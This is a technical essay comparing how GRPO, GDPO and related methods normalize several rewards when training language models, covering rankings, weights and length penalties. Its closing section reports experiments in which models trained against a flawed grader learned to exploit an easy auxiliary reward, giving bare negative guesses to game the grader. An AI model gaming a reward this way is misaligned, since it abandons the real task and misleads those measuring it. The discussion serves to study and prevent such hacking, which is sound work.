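The abstract of *MO-GRPO* describes the method as "preserving the order of preferences". The proof shows only that rescaling does not change MO-GRPO's own ranking of responses, which sometimes differs from the ranking by summed reward.

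Suppose a group of 16 responses is scored on three equally weighted criteria, A, C and D. Only one response passes A, while eight pass C and eight pass D. The response that passes A fails C and D, and another response fails A but passes C and D. Their totals are 1 and 2, so GRPO ranks the second response higher. Normalizing each criterion separately reverses the order, because the first response's sum becomes $3.87 - 1 - 1 = 1.87$ and the second's becomes $-0.26 + 1 + 1 = 1.74$. By the proposition, rescaling any criterion leaves this new order unchanged.

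### Three rewards for an image generator

Lyu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator, to draw text in a requested color. One reward measured text accuracy, another whether the text's color matched the prompt, and the third was PickScore, a learned measure of image quality and fit to the prompt. Their baseline, Flow-GRPO, added the three rewards with equal weights and then normalized the total.

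Multi-GRPO instead standardizes each reward within the group, which the paper calls reward-based grouping. It then takes the weighted sum and divides by the number of rewards. This division controls the sum's scale more simply than GDPO's batch step, but it overcorrects when the rewards are uncorrelated. With three such rewards of weight 1, the sum has a standard deviation of 1.73, and dividing by 3 reduces it to 0.58. The paper also reports results for a version without the division. The scores below are from the test prompts, with PickScore divided by 26.

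| Model | Color | Text accuracy | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.814 | 0.654 | 0.855 |
| Flow-GRPO (summed reward) | 0.947 | 0.943 | 0.869 |
| Multi-GRPO, divided by 3 | 0.952 | 0.938 | 0.897 |
| Multi-GRPO, undivided | 0.984 | 0.955 | 0.915 |

Under the summed reward, PickScore rose by 0.014, improving much less than the other two scores. Weighting by spread would produce this result if PickScore varied little within a group, which seems likely because it stays near 0.9 after the division by 26. Under Multi-GRPO with the division, PickScore rose by 0.041, about three times as much.

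Separate normalization accounts for only part of that difference, because Multi-GRPO also changes how the model generates its samples. It branches early in the process, so several images share the same beginning. In an ablation, branching alone improved PickScore only modestly, and adding separate normalization raised it further.

The undivided version did best on all three rewards. Its advantages are exactly three times as large as the divided version's, so the comparison is between two update sizes. Lyu and colleagues note that the learning rate can often compensate for such a factor when the number of rewards is small and fixed. They kept the division as their default because it should scale better to many rewards. Larger updates may also explain part of the undivided version's lead over Flow-GRPO, but the divided version probably had smaller updates than Flow-GRPO and still beat it on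 color and PickScore.

### Support in training libraries

Three widely available libraries document GDPO as an option, each under a different setting:

- In TRL, the setting is `multi_objective_aggregation="normalize_then_sum"`, according to Hugging Face's *Paper Index*.
- In verl, an open-source reinforcement learning library, the advantage estimator is called `gdpo`. The user lists the rewards in `gdpo_reward_keys` and can set their weights in `gdpo_reward_weights`. Without that second setting, every weight is 1.
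- In NeMo RL, the user chooses the method through the `name` field of `adv_estimator`. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo* lists GRPO, GDPO and Reinforce++ as the choices.

Hugging Face notes that the setting has an effect only with more than one reward function. A rubric score passed as a single total counts as one reward function, so the setting will not separate its criteria. The user has to pass the criterion scores individually.

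The implementations differ in small ways. verl adds 0.000001 to each spread, while the project page's code adds 0.0001. verl also computes the batch statistics over tokens instead of responses, so long responses count for more and the batch mean may not be zero. If long responses tend to score worse, the mean is negative, and subtracting it gives a small positive advantage even to a group whose responses all earned the same scores.

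Prompt-specific rubrics need extra work because verl takes a fixed list of named rewards, while the rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* have different criteria for each prompt. One solution is to put each rubric's criteria, in order, into numbered slots and fill unused slots with zeros. An unused slot is constant within its group, so it contributes nothing. Sharing a slot between unrelated criteria does not distort step 2, since each group contains responses to only one prompt. The weights are harder, because `gdpo_reward_weights` assigns one weight to each slot for all prompts, and slot 1 may hold an essential criterion in one rubric and an optional one in another.

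## Whether separate normalization keeps distinctions that a sum erases

According to *GDPO*, GRPO gives different combinations of rewards identical advantages when it normalizes their sum, and normalizing each reward before summing keeps the combinations distinct. The paper calls this loss of distinctions collapse.

"Collapse" covers two different losses, and separate normalization affects them differently. The first is a loss of scale between groups, in which a large difference between responses to one prompt produces the same advantages as a small difference between responses to another. The second is a tie within a group, in which responses to the same prompt pass different criteria but get the same advantage.

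### Two kinds of collapse

The smallest example has two responses and two pass/fail criteria of equal weight, so each total is 0, 1 or 2. The table gives the advantages for every pair of totals, calculated without GDPO's batch step.

| Totals | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), (1,1) or (2,2) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| (0,1) or (1,2) | −0.7071, +0.7071 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.7071, +0.7071 |
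| (0,2) | −0.7071, +0.7071 | −1, +1 | −1.4142, +1.4142 |

(These are the paper's figures, which use the standard deviation with $G-1$. With $G$, the GRPO advantages would be ±1 and the GDPO ones ±1 and ±2.)

Under GRPO, a response that scores higher than the other response in its group on both criteria gets no larger an advantage than one that scores higher on only one. This loss of scale appears only when we compare two groups, and it does not change the order of responses within each group.

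The totals (1,1) can also arise when one response passes only A and the other passes only B. GRPO gives both responses an advantage of zero. So does GDPO, because each response gets +0.7071 on one criterion and −0.7071 on the other, which sum to zero. In the paper's main example, then, separate normalization restores the scale but does not break this tie.

Leaving out the batch rescaling step does not matter here, because the step preserves every sign and cannot break a tie within a group. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) proves the claim about signs for a related method.

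### The argument in four claims

The reasoning in *GDPO* comes down to four claims:

1. GRPO gives the same advantages to groups with different reward vectors.
2. Some of these differences should affect the update. In particular, (0,2) should produce a stronger signal than (0,1).
3. Normalizing each reward separately yields more distinct sets of advantages.
4. More distinct advantages make a more precise training signal, and training converges better as a result.

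The table settles the claim about GRPO. The other three are less secure.

### Scale between groups

If the aim is to maximize the expected total, (0,2) should count for more than (0,1), because the gradient of that objective uses the centered totals, which are twice as large for (0,2). This is a reason not to divide by the standard deviation of the totals, but it isn't a reason to normalize the criteria separately. The column without the division has the same two-to-one ratio as GDPO's.

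For pass/fail criteria in groups of two or three responses, GDPO is exactly GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, followed by one rescaling of the whole batch. In a group of two, every criterion that varies has a standard deviation of 0.5, so GDPO divides them all by the same number, and the result is the centered total times a constant. The same is true in a group of three, where one pass and two passes both give a standard deviation of 0.471.

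*GDPO* rejects this alternative, partly because it adds few distinct advantages in larger groups and partly because the paper's training runs without the division failed on one of their two rewards.

In larger groups the two methods come apart, and GDPO keeps a peculiar kind of scale. Write $\rho_{jk}$ for the correlation between criteria $j$ and $k$ in the group. Before the batch step, the standard deviation of GDPO's sums is

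$$\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2 + 2\sum_{j<k} w_j w_k\,\rho_{jk}}$$

where both sums run over the criteria that vary. No $\sigma_k$ appears in it. The size of the advantages depends on how many criteria vary, how much weight they carry and how far they agree, and not at all on how far apart the scores are. Two responses that score 0.50 and 0.51 on a continuous criterion get the same standardized scores as two that score 0 and 1. With a single criterion, GDPO loses scale in just the way GRPO does.

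The dependence on agreement is still an advantage over GRPO. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), which trains with GDPO, explains that the totals barely vary when reward components offset each other. GRPO then divides by a number close to zero, which turns noise into large advantages.

In *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training image captioners, two responses score (0.20, 0.85) and (0.82, 0.18) on two rewards. If we add a third response that scores (0.90, 0.10), the totals are 1.05, 1.00 and 1.00, and GRPO's advantages are +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. GRPO turns a gap of 0.05 in the total, which a judge model could easily produce by accident, into a full-size update. If each reward is normalized separately before summing, the resulting advantages are all within 0.01 of zero.

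GRPO without the division handles this group well too, with advantages of +0.03, −0.02 and −0.02.

### The BalCapRL proof

Ye and colleagues also prove that, for continuous scores in groups of at least three responses, equal totals can give different decoupled advantages. They prove this by changing the scores of one response while holding the others fixed.

Under GRPO, those scores affect the mean and the standard deviation of the totals only through the response's own total. Its advantage is therefore some function $f(R_1)$, and any two reward vectors with the same total give the same result. Under decoupled normalization, the mean and spread of each criterion depend only on the scores for that criterion. The advantage then has the form $\sum_k w_k f_k(r_{k,1})$, with a separate function for each criterion. Now raise the score on criterion $p$ and lower it on criterion $q$ so that the weighted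 total stays the same. Using primes for the new scores, the advantage changes by

$$w_p\left[f_p(r'_{p,1}) - f_p(r_{p,1})\right] + w_q\left[f_q(r'_{q,1}) - f_q(r_{q,1})\right]$$

which the paper describes as "generically nonzero", because nothing forces the two terms to cancel.

If the third response in the captioning example scored (0.10, 0.90) instead of (0.90, 0.10), its total would still be 1.00 and its GRPO advantage would still be −0.71, but its decoupled advantage would fall from +0.01 to −0.08. The other two responses differ slightly more on the second reward than on the first (0.67 against 0.62), so a high score on the first raises the decoupled advantage slightly more.

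The proof correctly shows that the decoupled advantage can change while the total stays the same. It does not show that different reward vectors always get different advantages. No such proof is possible for continuous scores, because any continuous function that maps several scores to one number must give some different vectors the same value. The result also holds only "generically", with exceptions that are rare for continuous scores but common for pass/fail scores, where they include every group of two or three responses.

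### A weighted sum with different weights

For two responses in the same group, the comparison is simpler than in the proof, because they share the same means and spreads. GDPO's sum can be rearranged as

$$D_i = \sum_k \frac{w_k}{\sigma_k}\, r_{k,i} \;-\; \sum_k \frac{w_k\,\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

The last term is the same for every response in the group, so GDPO orders those responses by a weighted sum of their scores, as GRPO does, but with coefficients $w_k/\sigma_k$ instead of $w_k$.

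*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo et al., 2026) derives the same coefficients from the training objective. If we treat each criterion's mean reward and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ as constants, GDPO's expected update for a given prompt follows the gradient of a weighted sum of expected rewards, in which criterion $k$ has weight $w_k/\sigma_k$.

Any weighted sum of rewards gives some different reward vectors the same total. If each reward vector is a point in a space with one axis per criterion, responses that tie under GRPO lie on a common plane (a line, if there are two criteria). GDPO normalizes each criterion separately, which changes the coefficients and tilts the plane. Responses that tied under GRPO then usually receive different advantages, but responses that GRPO distinguished can tie.

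GDPO can create ties between responses that a summed reward keeps apart. Suppose that in a group of 16, one response passes A, six pass C and six pass D, and all three criteria have weight 1. The spread is 0.242 for A and exactly twice that for C and D. GDPO divides by the spread, so a pass on A is worth 4.13 more than a fail, and a pass on C or D is worth 2.07 more. A response that passes only A therefore ties with one that passes both C and D, apart from the tiny constant that implementations add to each spread. Their summed rewards are 1 and 2.

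### The three-response example

*GDPO* gives one worked example of a tie within a group. Three responses each have a total reward of 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. The paper states that these totals may come from different scores, such as $r_1 = (1,1,0)$ and $r_2 = (0,0,1)$, "for which GDPO would yield non-zero advantages". If the two rewards have equal weights, however, GDPO's advantages are also all zero.

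| Response | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | Standardized $r_1$ | Standardized $r_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.707 | −0.707 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | +0.707 | −0.707 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −1.414 | +1.414 | 0 |

The two standardized columns are exact opposites. Using $G-1$ in the standard deviation changes the entries to 0.577 and 1.155, but the sums are still zero.

This happens whenever two equally weighted criteria have a constant total, in a group of any size and for continuous scores as well. If the total is always $c$, then $r_2 = c - r_1$. Subtracting from a constant flips each deviation from the mean and leaves the spread unchanged:

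$$z_{2,i} = \frac{(c - r_{1,i}) - (c - \mu_1)}{\sigma_1} = -z_{1,i}$$

With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ the sum is $(w_1 - w_2)\,z_{1,i}$, which vanishes when the weights are equal.

If the weights are 1.0 and 0.7 instead, both methods favor the responses that pass the heavier criterion. GRPO's advantages are $z_{1,i}$, while GDPO's are $0.3\,z_{1,i}$ before the batch step. GDPO thus produces a small update when two criteria of similar importance trade off, which seems sensible, but it ranks the responses in the same order as GRPO.

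The mistake doesn't affect the algorithm, but the sentence containing it is the paper's only worked example of the kind of collapse that matters most for rubrics. A correct example has to be larger. When pass/fail criteria have equal weights and every response in the group has the same total, GDPO's advantages are all zero unless at least three criteria vary and there are at least four responses. The bicarbonate table, with criteria A, B and C and four responses, is as small as a correct example can be.

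### Counting distinct advantages

To support the claim about distinct advantages, *GDPO* plots how many different sets of advantages each method can produce. One plot fixes the number of rewards at 2 and varies the number of responses from 2 to 16, and the other fixes the number of responses at 4 and varies the number of rewards from 2 to 8. GDPO has the highest count in both, and its lead grows as responses or rewards are added. Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO increases its count comparatively little.

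When four responses are each graded pass/fail on two equally weighted criteria, GRPO can produce 7 different sets of advantages, ignoring the order of the responses. GRPO without division by the standard deviation can produce 10, and GDPO can produce 14.

Most of GDPO's increase is scale again. Its list contains (1, 1, −1, −1), for example, and also that set multiplied by 1.15 and by 2. Five of the seven additional sets are multiples of others in this way. Only two come from breaking a tie within a group:

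- One response passes only A, two pass only C, and one passes neither. The first three have equal totals. GDPO gives +0.73 to the response with A and +0.42 to each response with C.
- One response passes both criteria, two pass only A, and one passes only C. The last three have equal totals. GDPO gives −0.42 to each response with A and −0.73 to the one with C.

Larger groups allow more different spreads, so tie-breaking should account for more of the count in them. With binary rewards, a group of four has only two possible nonzero spreads, and they are close together (0.50 and 0.58 with $G-1$ in the denominator). Olaleye and colleagues, who report these values, conclude that GDPO's reweighting matters mainly for continuous rewards. That conclusion is right for their groups of four but not for groups of 16 or 64.

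A more serious objection is that the number of distinct values is a poor measure of the signal's quality. The four bicarbonate responses all have a total of 1 when A, B and C each have a weight of 1. If the weights are changed to 1.02, 1.01 and 1, the totals become 1.02, 1.01, 1 and 1, and GRPO's advantages become +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. GRPO now produces three distinct values, one more than GDPO does for the same group, and all of them are of substantial size. The training signal is no more informative, however, because the weights were arbitrary. Random weights would separate almost every pair of different reward vectors.

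Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LightningRL*, measured collapse during training. They trained diffusion language models, which can generate several tokens at once, with one reward for correctness (1 or −1) and another for the number of tokens per step. Their "collapse ratio" is the share of response pairs in a group whose advantages differ by less than a small threshold. Decoupled normalization lowered this ratio substantially on grade-school mathematics problems.

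But this ratio counts near-ties, which depend on the weights. Two correct responses with different speeds already have different totals. GRPO divides the difference in speed by the spread of the totals, so the gap between their advantages can be small when correctness dominates. Decoupling divides by the spread of the speed reward instead. If speed has less spread than correctness, this makes the gap larger, just as a higher weight on speed would. *LightningRL* also reports smoother training with decoupling, which may well come from the better balance between the two rewards.

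Another comparison suggests that results can improve without finer distinctions within a group. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the centered total and changes only its divisor, which becomes the square root of the sum of all the correlations between rewards, including each reward's correlation with itself. This multiplies every GRPO advantage in a group by the same factor, so any two responses that tie under GRPO still tie.

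Four sizes of a coding model were trained with seven rewards, including ones for valid syntax and passing all tests. GDPO's average score on four benchmarks was within 0.2 points of GRPO's for three of the sizes and 1.6 points higher for the largest. CorrGRPO beat GDPO at every size, by 1.0 to 2.6 points.

This is weak evidence about ties. One of the seven rewards is a continuous measure of similarity to a reference program, so exact ties between totals would have been uncommon. CorrGRPO's divisor also changes the overall size of the updates, which could explain some of its lead. But the results fit the view that differences in scale between groups matter at least as much as ties within them. The earlier finding of Yazdani and colleagues also fits this view, since their reward broke many ties between responses with equal pass counts but clearly helped only one of three models.

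### Which response wins the tie

In the bicarbonate table, GDPO breaks the tie in favor of the responses that pass rarer criteria. Responses 1 and 2 get +0.155 because one is the only response to pass A and the other is the only one to pass B. Responses 3 and 4 both pass C and get −0.155. The example doesn't show whether this is a sensible way to break ties.

This has some merit, because if few responses give the safe dose, each one that does is a rare example of behavior the policy needs to learn. A summed reward with equal weights does not account for that rarity.

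However, GDPO gives the larger coefficient to the criterion with the smaller spread, whether its passes are rare or common. In the second tie-breaking case above, three responses pass A and two pass C, and GDPO breaks the tie in favor of the responses that pass A, the more common pass. It penalizes the other response for failing a criterion that the rest of the group passed. That penalty may be reasonable, but scarcity cannot justify it.

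The direction of the update also depends on chance. Suppose response 4 had passed only A instead of only C. Every total would still be 1, but A would have two passes, and B and C one each. Response 1's advantage would flip from +0.155 to −0.155, so the update would make the same text less likely instead of more likely. Under GRPO, its advantage would be zero in both groups. With four responses, one draw can easily change which pass is rare. Larger groups estimate the pass rates better, so these flips should become less frequent.

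Weighting criteria by the spread of their scores might be an improvement if the equal weights were just a default, but only training results could show that. If the rubric's author chose equal weights deliberately, this reweighting is unwanted.

### Dominance and lost credit

With positive weights, both methods give a dominant response a higher advantage than the response it dominates. One response dominates another if it scores at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. GDPO preserves this order because its coefficients $w_k/\sigma_k$ are positive for all criteria that vary. For example, a response that gives the safe dose and explains it stays ahead of an otherwise identical response that only gives the dose.

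GRPO also guarantees this, because its coefficients are the positive weights themselves. The method that Olaleye and colleagues propose does not, because it corrects for correlated rewards and can give a reward a negative coefficient.

When neither response is dominant, each is better on some criteria, and the coefficients determine which ranks higher. In this case, GRPO and GDPO can rank the two responses differently.

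Neither method preserves information about which criterion earned the credit. Responses 1 and 2 in the bicarbonate table have the same decoupled advantage, although they pass different criteria. The policy update uses only the sum of the standardized scores, so the sentence in response 1 that failed criterion B gets the same advantage as the rest of the response.

The update is a weighted sum of the separate criteria's contributions, so opposing contributions still cancel. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects to GDPO on these grounds, calling it "a form of implicit reward weighting".

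## What a criterion's weight means after separate normalization

Separate normalization changes the coefficients on the criteria, so a stated weight of 1.0 or 0.7 no longer gives the value of a pass. Deriving the objective that GDPO's updates follow shows the weight's actual effect.

### The objective behind the update

Take one prompt $x$ and write $J_k(x)$ for the policy's expected score on criterion $k$. Before the batch step, GDPO's advantage is $D = \sum_k w_k (r_k-\mu_k)/\sigma_k$. The policy gradient multiplies it by $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ and averages over responses. If we treat $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ as constants, the average is

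$$\mathbb{E}\left[D\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \sum_k \frac{w_k}{\sigma_k(x)}\,\nabla_\theta J_k(x)$$

The means $\mu_k$ drop out, as any constant baseline does. Averaging over prompts gives the objective in a proposition by Olaleye and colleagues:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_k \frac{w_k}{\sigma_k(x)}\,J_k(x)\right]$$

GDPO's batch-level normalization divides every advantage by the same number, which changes only the size of the update. The proposition leaves out clipping, the KL penalty and any normalization by response length. It also treats $\sigma_k(x)$ as fixed, so the formula gives the direction of a single update. The next update may have different coefficients because $\sigma_k(x)$ changes as the policy learns.

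A rise of $\sigma_k(x)$ in the expected score adds $w_k$ to this objective. The weight is therefore the value of one standard deviation of improvement, and the value of a pass depends on the prompt. Suppose both weights are 1, one response in eight gives the safe dose, and half use the patient's values. The coefficients $w_k/\sigma_k(x)$ are then 3.02 and 2.00, so one pass on the dose is worth about 1.5 passes on the values. On a prompt with the two pass rates swapped, it is worth about two thirds of one. Under a summed reward with equal weights, the two passes are worth the same on both prompts.

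### The arcsine objective for pass/fail criteria

For pass/fail criteria we can drop the assumption that the spread is constant. The expected score is the pass rate $p_k(x)$, and in a very large group the spread is $\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$. The coefficient on $\nabla_\theta p_k$ is then $w_k/\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$, which is the derivative of $w_k \cdot 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_k}$. In this limit GDPO performs gradient ascent on

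$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_k w_k \cdot 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_k(x)}\right]$$

with a step size that the batch divisor sets.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derived the arcsine for GRPO with a single pass/fail reward. They showed that several training algorithms maximize an increasing function of the probability of a correct answer. The function is the probability itself for REINFORCE with raw rewards, close to the logarithm of the probability for a method that trains only on correct samples, and close to the arcsine of its square root for GRPO. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) also proves the GRPO result.

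The formula for a single reward extends easily to several criteria, because GDPO standardizes each criterion the way GRPO standardizes its only reward, and the update is linear in the standardized scores. GRPO with a summed reward has no comparable formula in terms of the pass rates alone, because it divides by the spread of the totals, which also depends on how often the same response passes two criteria.

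Gains in pass rate near 0 or 100% add much more to $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ than equal gains in the middle. Raising the rate from 0 to 10%, or from 90% to 100%, adds 0.64, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.20. Raising it from 0 to 100% adds $\pi$ for every criterion, so two criteria that the policy takes from 0 to 100% contribute to the objective in exactly the ratio of their stated weights.

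Real groups soften this considerably. Davis and Recht also give the exact function for a finite group, and its derivative is the average coefficient on $\nabla_\theta p_k$ when $w_k = 1$:

| Pass rate | Groups of 4 | Groups of 16 | Very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.73 | 3.73 | 10.05 |
| 10% | 1.69 | 2.85 | 3.33 |
| 50% | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.00 |

These values ignore the small constant in the denominator. When passes are rare, most small groups contain none, so they contribute nothing and lower the average. In groups of four, GDPO gives rare passes barely more weight than common ones on average, although it can still reorder the responses in a particular group. In groups of 16, the coefficient at a 1% pass rate is about twice that at 50%.

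Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the arcsine, or any other such function, to the plain probability, because for one prompt and one reward every increasing function of the probability is maximized at the same point. That argument does not extend to competing criteria.

Suppose the model can answer the bicarbonate question in two styles. The first gives the safe dose 10% of the time and uses the patient's values 50% of the time. The second never gives the safe dose but uses the patient's values 65% of the time. With equal weights, the expected totals are 0.60 and 0.65, so the summed reward favors the second style. The arcsine objective is 2.21 for the first style and 1.88 for the second, and no mixture of the two scores higher than the first.

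If the model can learn to write a response that passes every criterion, that response maximizes both objectives, and the two methods differ only in how training gets there. The methods can lead to different policies when criteria compete or the model cannot satisfy all of them.

### A rare pass against two common ones

The coefficients explain why the ranking changes in the earlier group of 16, where one response passes A, eight pass C and eight pass D, and each criterion has weight 1. Passing A adds $1/0.242 = 4.13$, while passing C and passing D each add $1/0.5 = 2$, so a response that passes only A (4.13) ranks above one that passes only C and D (4).

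A small change would undo this reversal. If A had a weight of 0.96, the order would match that of the summed reward. The same would happen if a second response passed A, because the coefficient would fall to 3.02. As the policy improves on A, this particular reversal soon disappears.

Larger groups allow stronger reversals because the coefficient of a single pass is $G/\sqrt{G-1}$. This is 3.02 in a group of eight, more than one common pass but less than two, and 8.06 in a group of 64, more than four common passes. Increasing the group size to reduce noise therefore also increases how much a rare pass can outweigh.

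Reversals can occur even when the weights are unequal. With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues assigned to their labels, an "important" criterion that one response in 16 passes has a coefficient of $0.7 \times 4.13 = 2.89$, while an "essential" criterion that half the group passes has a coefficient of 2.00. A response that passes only the important criterion would therefore rank above one that passes only the essential criterion, contrary to the plain meaning of the labels.

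### Two readings of a weight

Whether such a reversal is an error depends on what the rubric's author meant by the weight. The weight could mean the value of a raw point. In that case, if an essential criterion has weight 1.0 and an important one has weight 0.7, passing two important criteria is worth more than passing one essential criterion, on every prompt and at every stage of training. Olaleye and colleagues note that summing before normalization follows this reading.

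The main advantage of treating weights as raw points is that a rubric writer can choose them without knowing anything about the model. A clinician can judge whether explaining a partial correction matters as much as showing the calculation, but cannot know how often a half-trained model will do either. Many rubric evaluations also report a weighted sum of passes, so training on raw points optimizes that same quantity.

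The other reading treats a weight as a share of influence over the update. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that in GDPO each reward contributes in proportion to its weight, with example weights of 1.0 for correctness and 0.5 for format. The main argument for this reading is that high-variance components can dominate a sum, as Kim and colleagues warn.

The author's weights set the ratio only between criteria that vary within the group, and the policy determines which ones do. If correctness and format both vary, their contributions have standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.5, as intended. If they are also uncorrelated, correctness supplies 80% of the variance and format 20%. If every response is correct, format supplies all of it.

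The first reading suits rubrics with deliberately chosen weights, and the second suits learned scores on arbitrary scales. Under either reading, a weight sets how much of one criterion can be traded for another. Many rubric writers want a strict priority instead, such as never giving up correctness for any gain in brevity.

### Lowering the weight on length

*GDPO* tested whether weights could express that kind of priority. It trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, on competition mathematics with two pass/fail rewards, one for a correct answer and one for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. It kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1.0 to 0.25. The table gives accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, followed by the share of responses over the limit.

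| Length weight | GRPO: accuracy / over limit | GDPO: accuracy / over limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% |

Before training, the model scored 55.4% and exceeded the limit on 85.6% of its responses. Halving the length weight barely increased the share of responses over the limit under either method. That share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25, where more than 95% of responses still stayed within 4,000 tokens.

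*GDPO* attributes this to a difference in difficulty, because a model can learn to write short responses much faster than to solve hard problems. The formulas suggest more specific reasons, which differ by method. Under GRPO, the length weight cancels whenever all the responses to a prompt are correct or all are wrong. Under GDPO, the weight does not cancel within the group, but the coefficient on length grows as violations become rare.

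The next table uses an example group of 16 responses. Eight are correct, and one of those eight is the only response that is too long. The table gives GDPO's sums, before the batch step, for that response and for a short wrong one. The two right-hand columns use a conditioned length reward, which gives credit for length only if the answer is correct.

| Length weight | Long, correct | Short, wrong | Long, correct (conditioned) | Short, wrong (conditioned) |
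|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −2.87 | −0.74 | +0.12 | −1.88 |
| 0.75 | −1.90 | −0.81 | +0.34 | −1.66 |
| 0.5 | −0.94 | −0.87 | +0.56 | −1.44 |
| 0.25 | +0.03 | −0.94 | +0.78 | −1.22 |

With the ordinary length reward, the wrong answer ranks above the correct one at every weight except 0.25. The threshold is 0.48, which falls between the same two settings as the visible change in the training runs. This match may be partly luck, because the threshold depends on the mix of responses in the group. But the example shows that a correct answer can fail to rank first even when the stated weights favor correctness two to one.

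A summed reward would rank the correct answer higher at any length weight below 1, but it can still discourage that answer. In this group, GRPO gives the correct answer a negative advantage if the length weight is above 0.53. *GDEPO* (2026) proves more generally that other reward components can make a correct response's advantage negative under GRPO.

### Conditioning length on correctness

The conditioned reward used in *GDPO* is 1 if the response is within the limit and its answer is correct, and 0 otherwise. This is also called gating. It produced a much larger change than adjusting the weight had:

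| Conditioned length weight | GRPO: accuracy / over limit | GDPO: accuracy / over limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

With both weights at 1, conditioning raised AIME accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% under GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% under GDPO. Allowing longer responses presumably produced some of the gain, but it can't fully explain the GDPO result, because the GDPO-trained model was more accurate than the untrained one and exceeded the length limit far less often.

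GDPO also had the better trade-off between accuracy and length. The same stated weight can affect training differently under the two methods, so it is fairer to compare GDPO with every GRPO setting tested. No GRPO setting reached 57.7% accuracy or brought the share of long responses below 29%. The accuracy difference is less certain than the length difference, because 4.4 points on a 30-question AIME exam is little more than one question.

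According to *GDPO*, conditioning also makes the weights behave more predictably. On AIME this is clearly true of GRPO, whose share of long responses rises with each reduction in the weight. GDPO's share jumps from 12.3% to 31.9% at the first reduction and then barely changes, so its weight still does not give fine control.

### Why a condition can express priority

Without the condition, a long correct response has (correctness, length) scores of (1,0) and a short wrong one has (0,1), so the coefficients determine which ranks higher. Making the length reward conditional on correctness changes the wrong response's scores to (0,0). The correct response then scores higher on correctness and the same on length, so it ranks higher under any positive coefficients, including GDPO's $w_k/\sigma_k$. In the worked group, the gap between the two responses is 2.00 at every length weight.

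Giving the main task a larger weight does not guarantee that a policy will favor it when success is uncertain. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo et al., 2026) analyzes a simple model in which a policy can either collect an easy auxiliary reward or attempt the main task, but no response can earn both rewards. The easy reward always gives $w_A$, while an attempt earns $w_P$ with probability $\rho$. The expected total favors the attempt only if $\rho w_P > w_A$. With $w_P = 0.9$ and $w_A = 0.1$, the policy has to succeed more than about 11% of the time, so the easy reward is the better choice on a prompt that it solves 5% of the time.

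Under the raw-point reading, that is the correct choice, because a certain 0.1 is worth more than a 5% chance of 0.9. If a rubric author still wants the model to attempt the problem, no fixed weight can express that preference on every prompt. A smaller auxiliary weight lowers the success rate at which an attempt becomes worthwhile, but there may always be harder prompts below that rate.

GRPO has a further problem. In any group where no response solves the task, normalization cancels $w_A$, so the easy reward produces full-size advantages. GDPO would keep the stated weight in such a group, but the update would still favor responses that earn the easy reward. If the easy reward is given only when the task is solved, every response in the group earns zero and the group produces no update.

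Li and colleagues prove that for a policy with three possible actions, GRPO's average updates lead to the main task from any starting point when the auxiliary reward is given only on success. The theorem requires only some chance of success and a positive auxiliary weight. Because it covers such a simple policy, the training runs are more informative about language models than the theorem is.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues imitated a flaw in a grader by giving the auxiliary reward to any negative final answer. The correct answer was negative for only about 5% of the problems. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5, and every run ended with almost all answers negative and 2% to 3% correct, compared with 31% correct under gating. For the larger Qwen3-4B, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 avoided the collapse, so a weight that is safe for one model may not be for another.

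MO-GRPO, which normalizes each reward separately, collapsed on both models, so separate normalization at equal weights was not enough to prevent collapse. This result does not show whether GDPO with a small auxiliary weight would have delayed or prevented it.

The auxiliary reward can be useful when it is conditional. With a conditional reward for responses under 200 tokens, Qwen3-4B averaged 175 tokens and solved 58.1% of problems in at least one of four attempts. Training on correctness alone raised this to 63.4%, but responses averaged 310 tokens. Adding the length reward to the correctness reward unconditionally reduced it to 22.0%, with nine-token responses that were mostly bare guesses.

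The gate in those runs gives a response the reward

$$R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}$$

where $R_P$ is correctness, $R_A$ is the auxiliary reward and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. Under GRPO, this is equivalent to adding a conditioned auxiliary reward with weight $\lambda$, since the denominator cancels. Correctness earns credit even without the auxiliary reward, which is essential. Li and colleagues also tried paying only for responses that earned both, and Qwen3-4B again fell to about 22% with nine-token answers.

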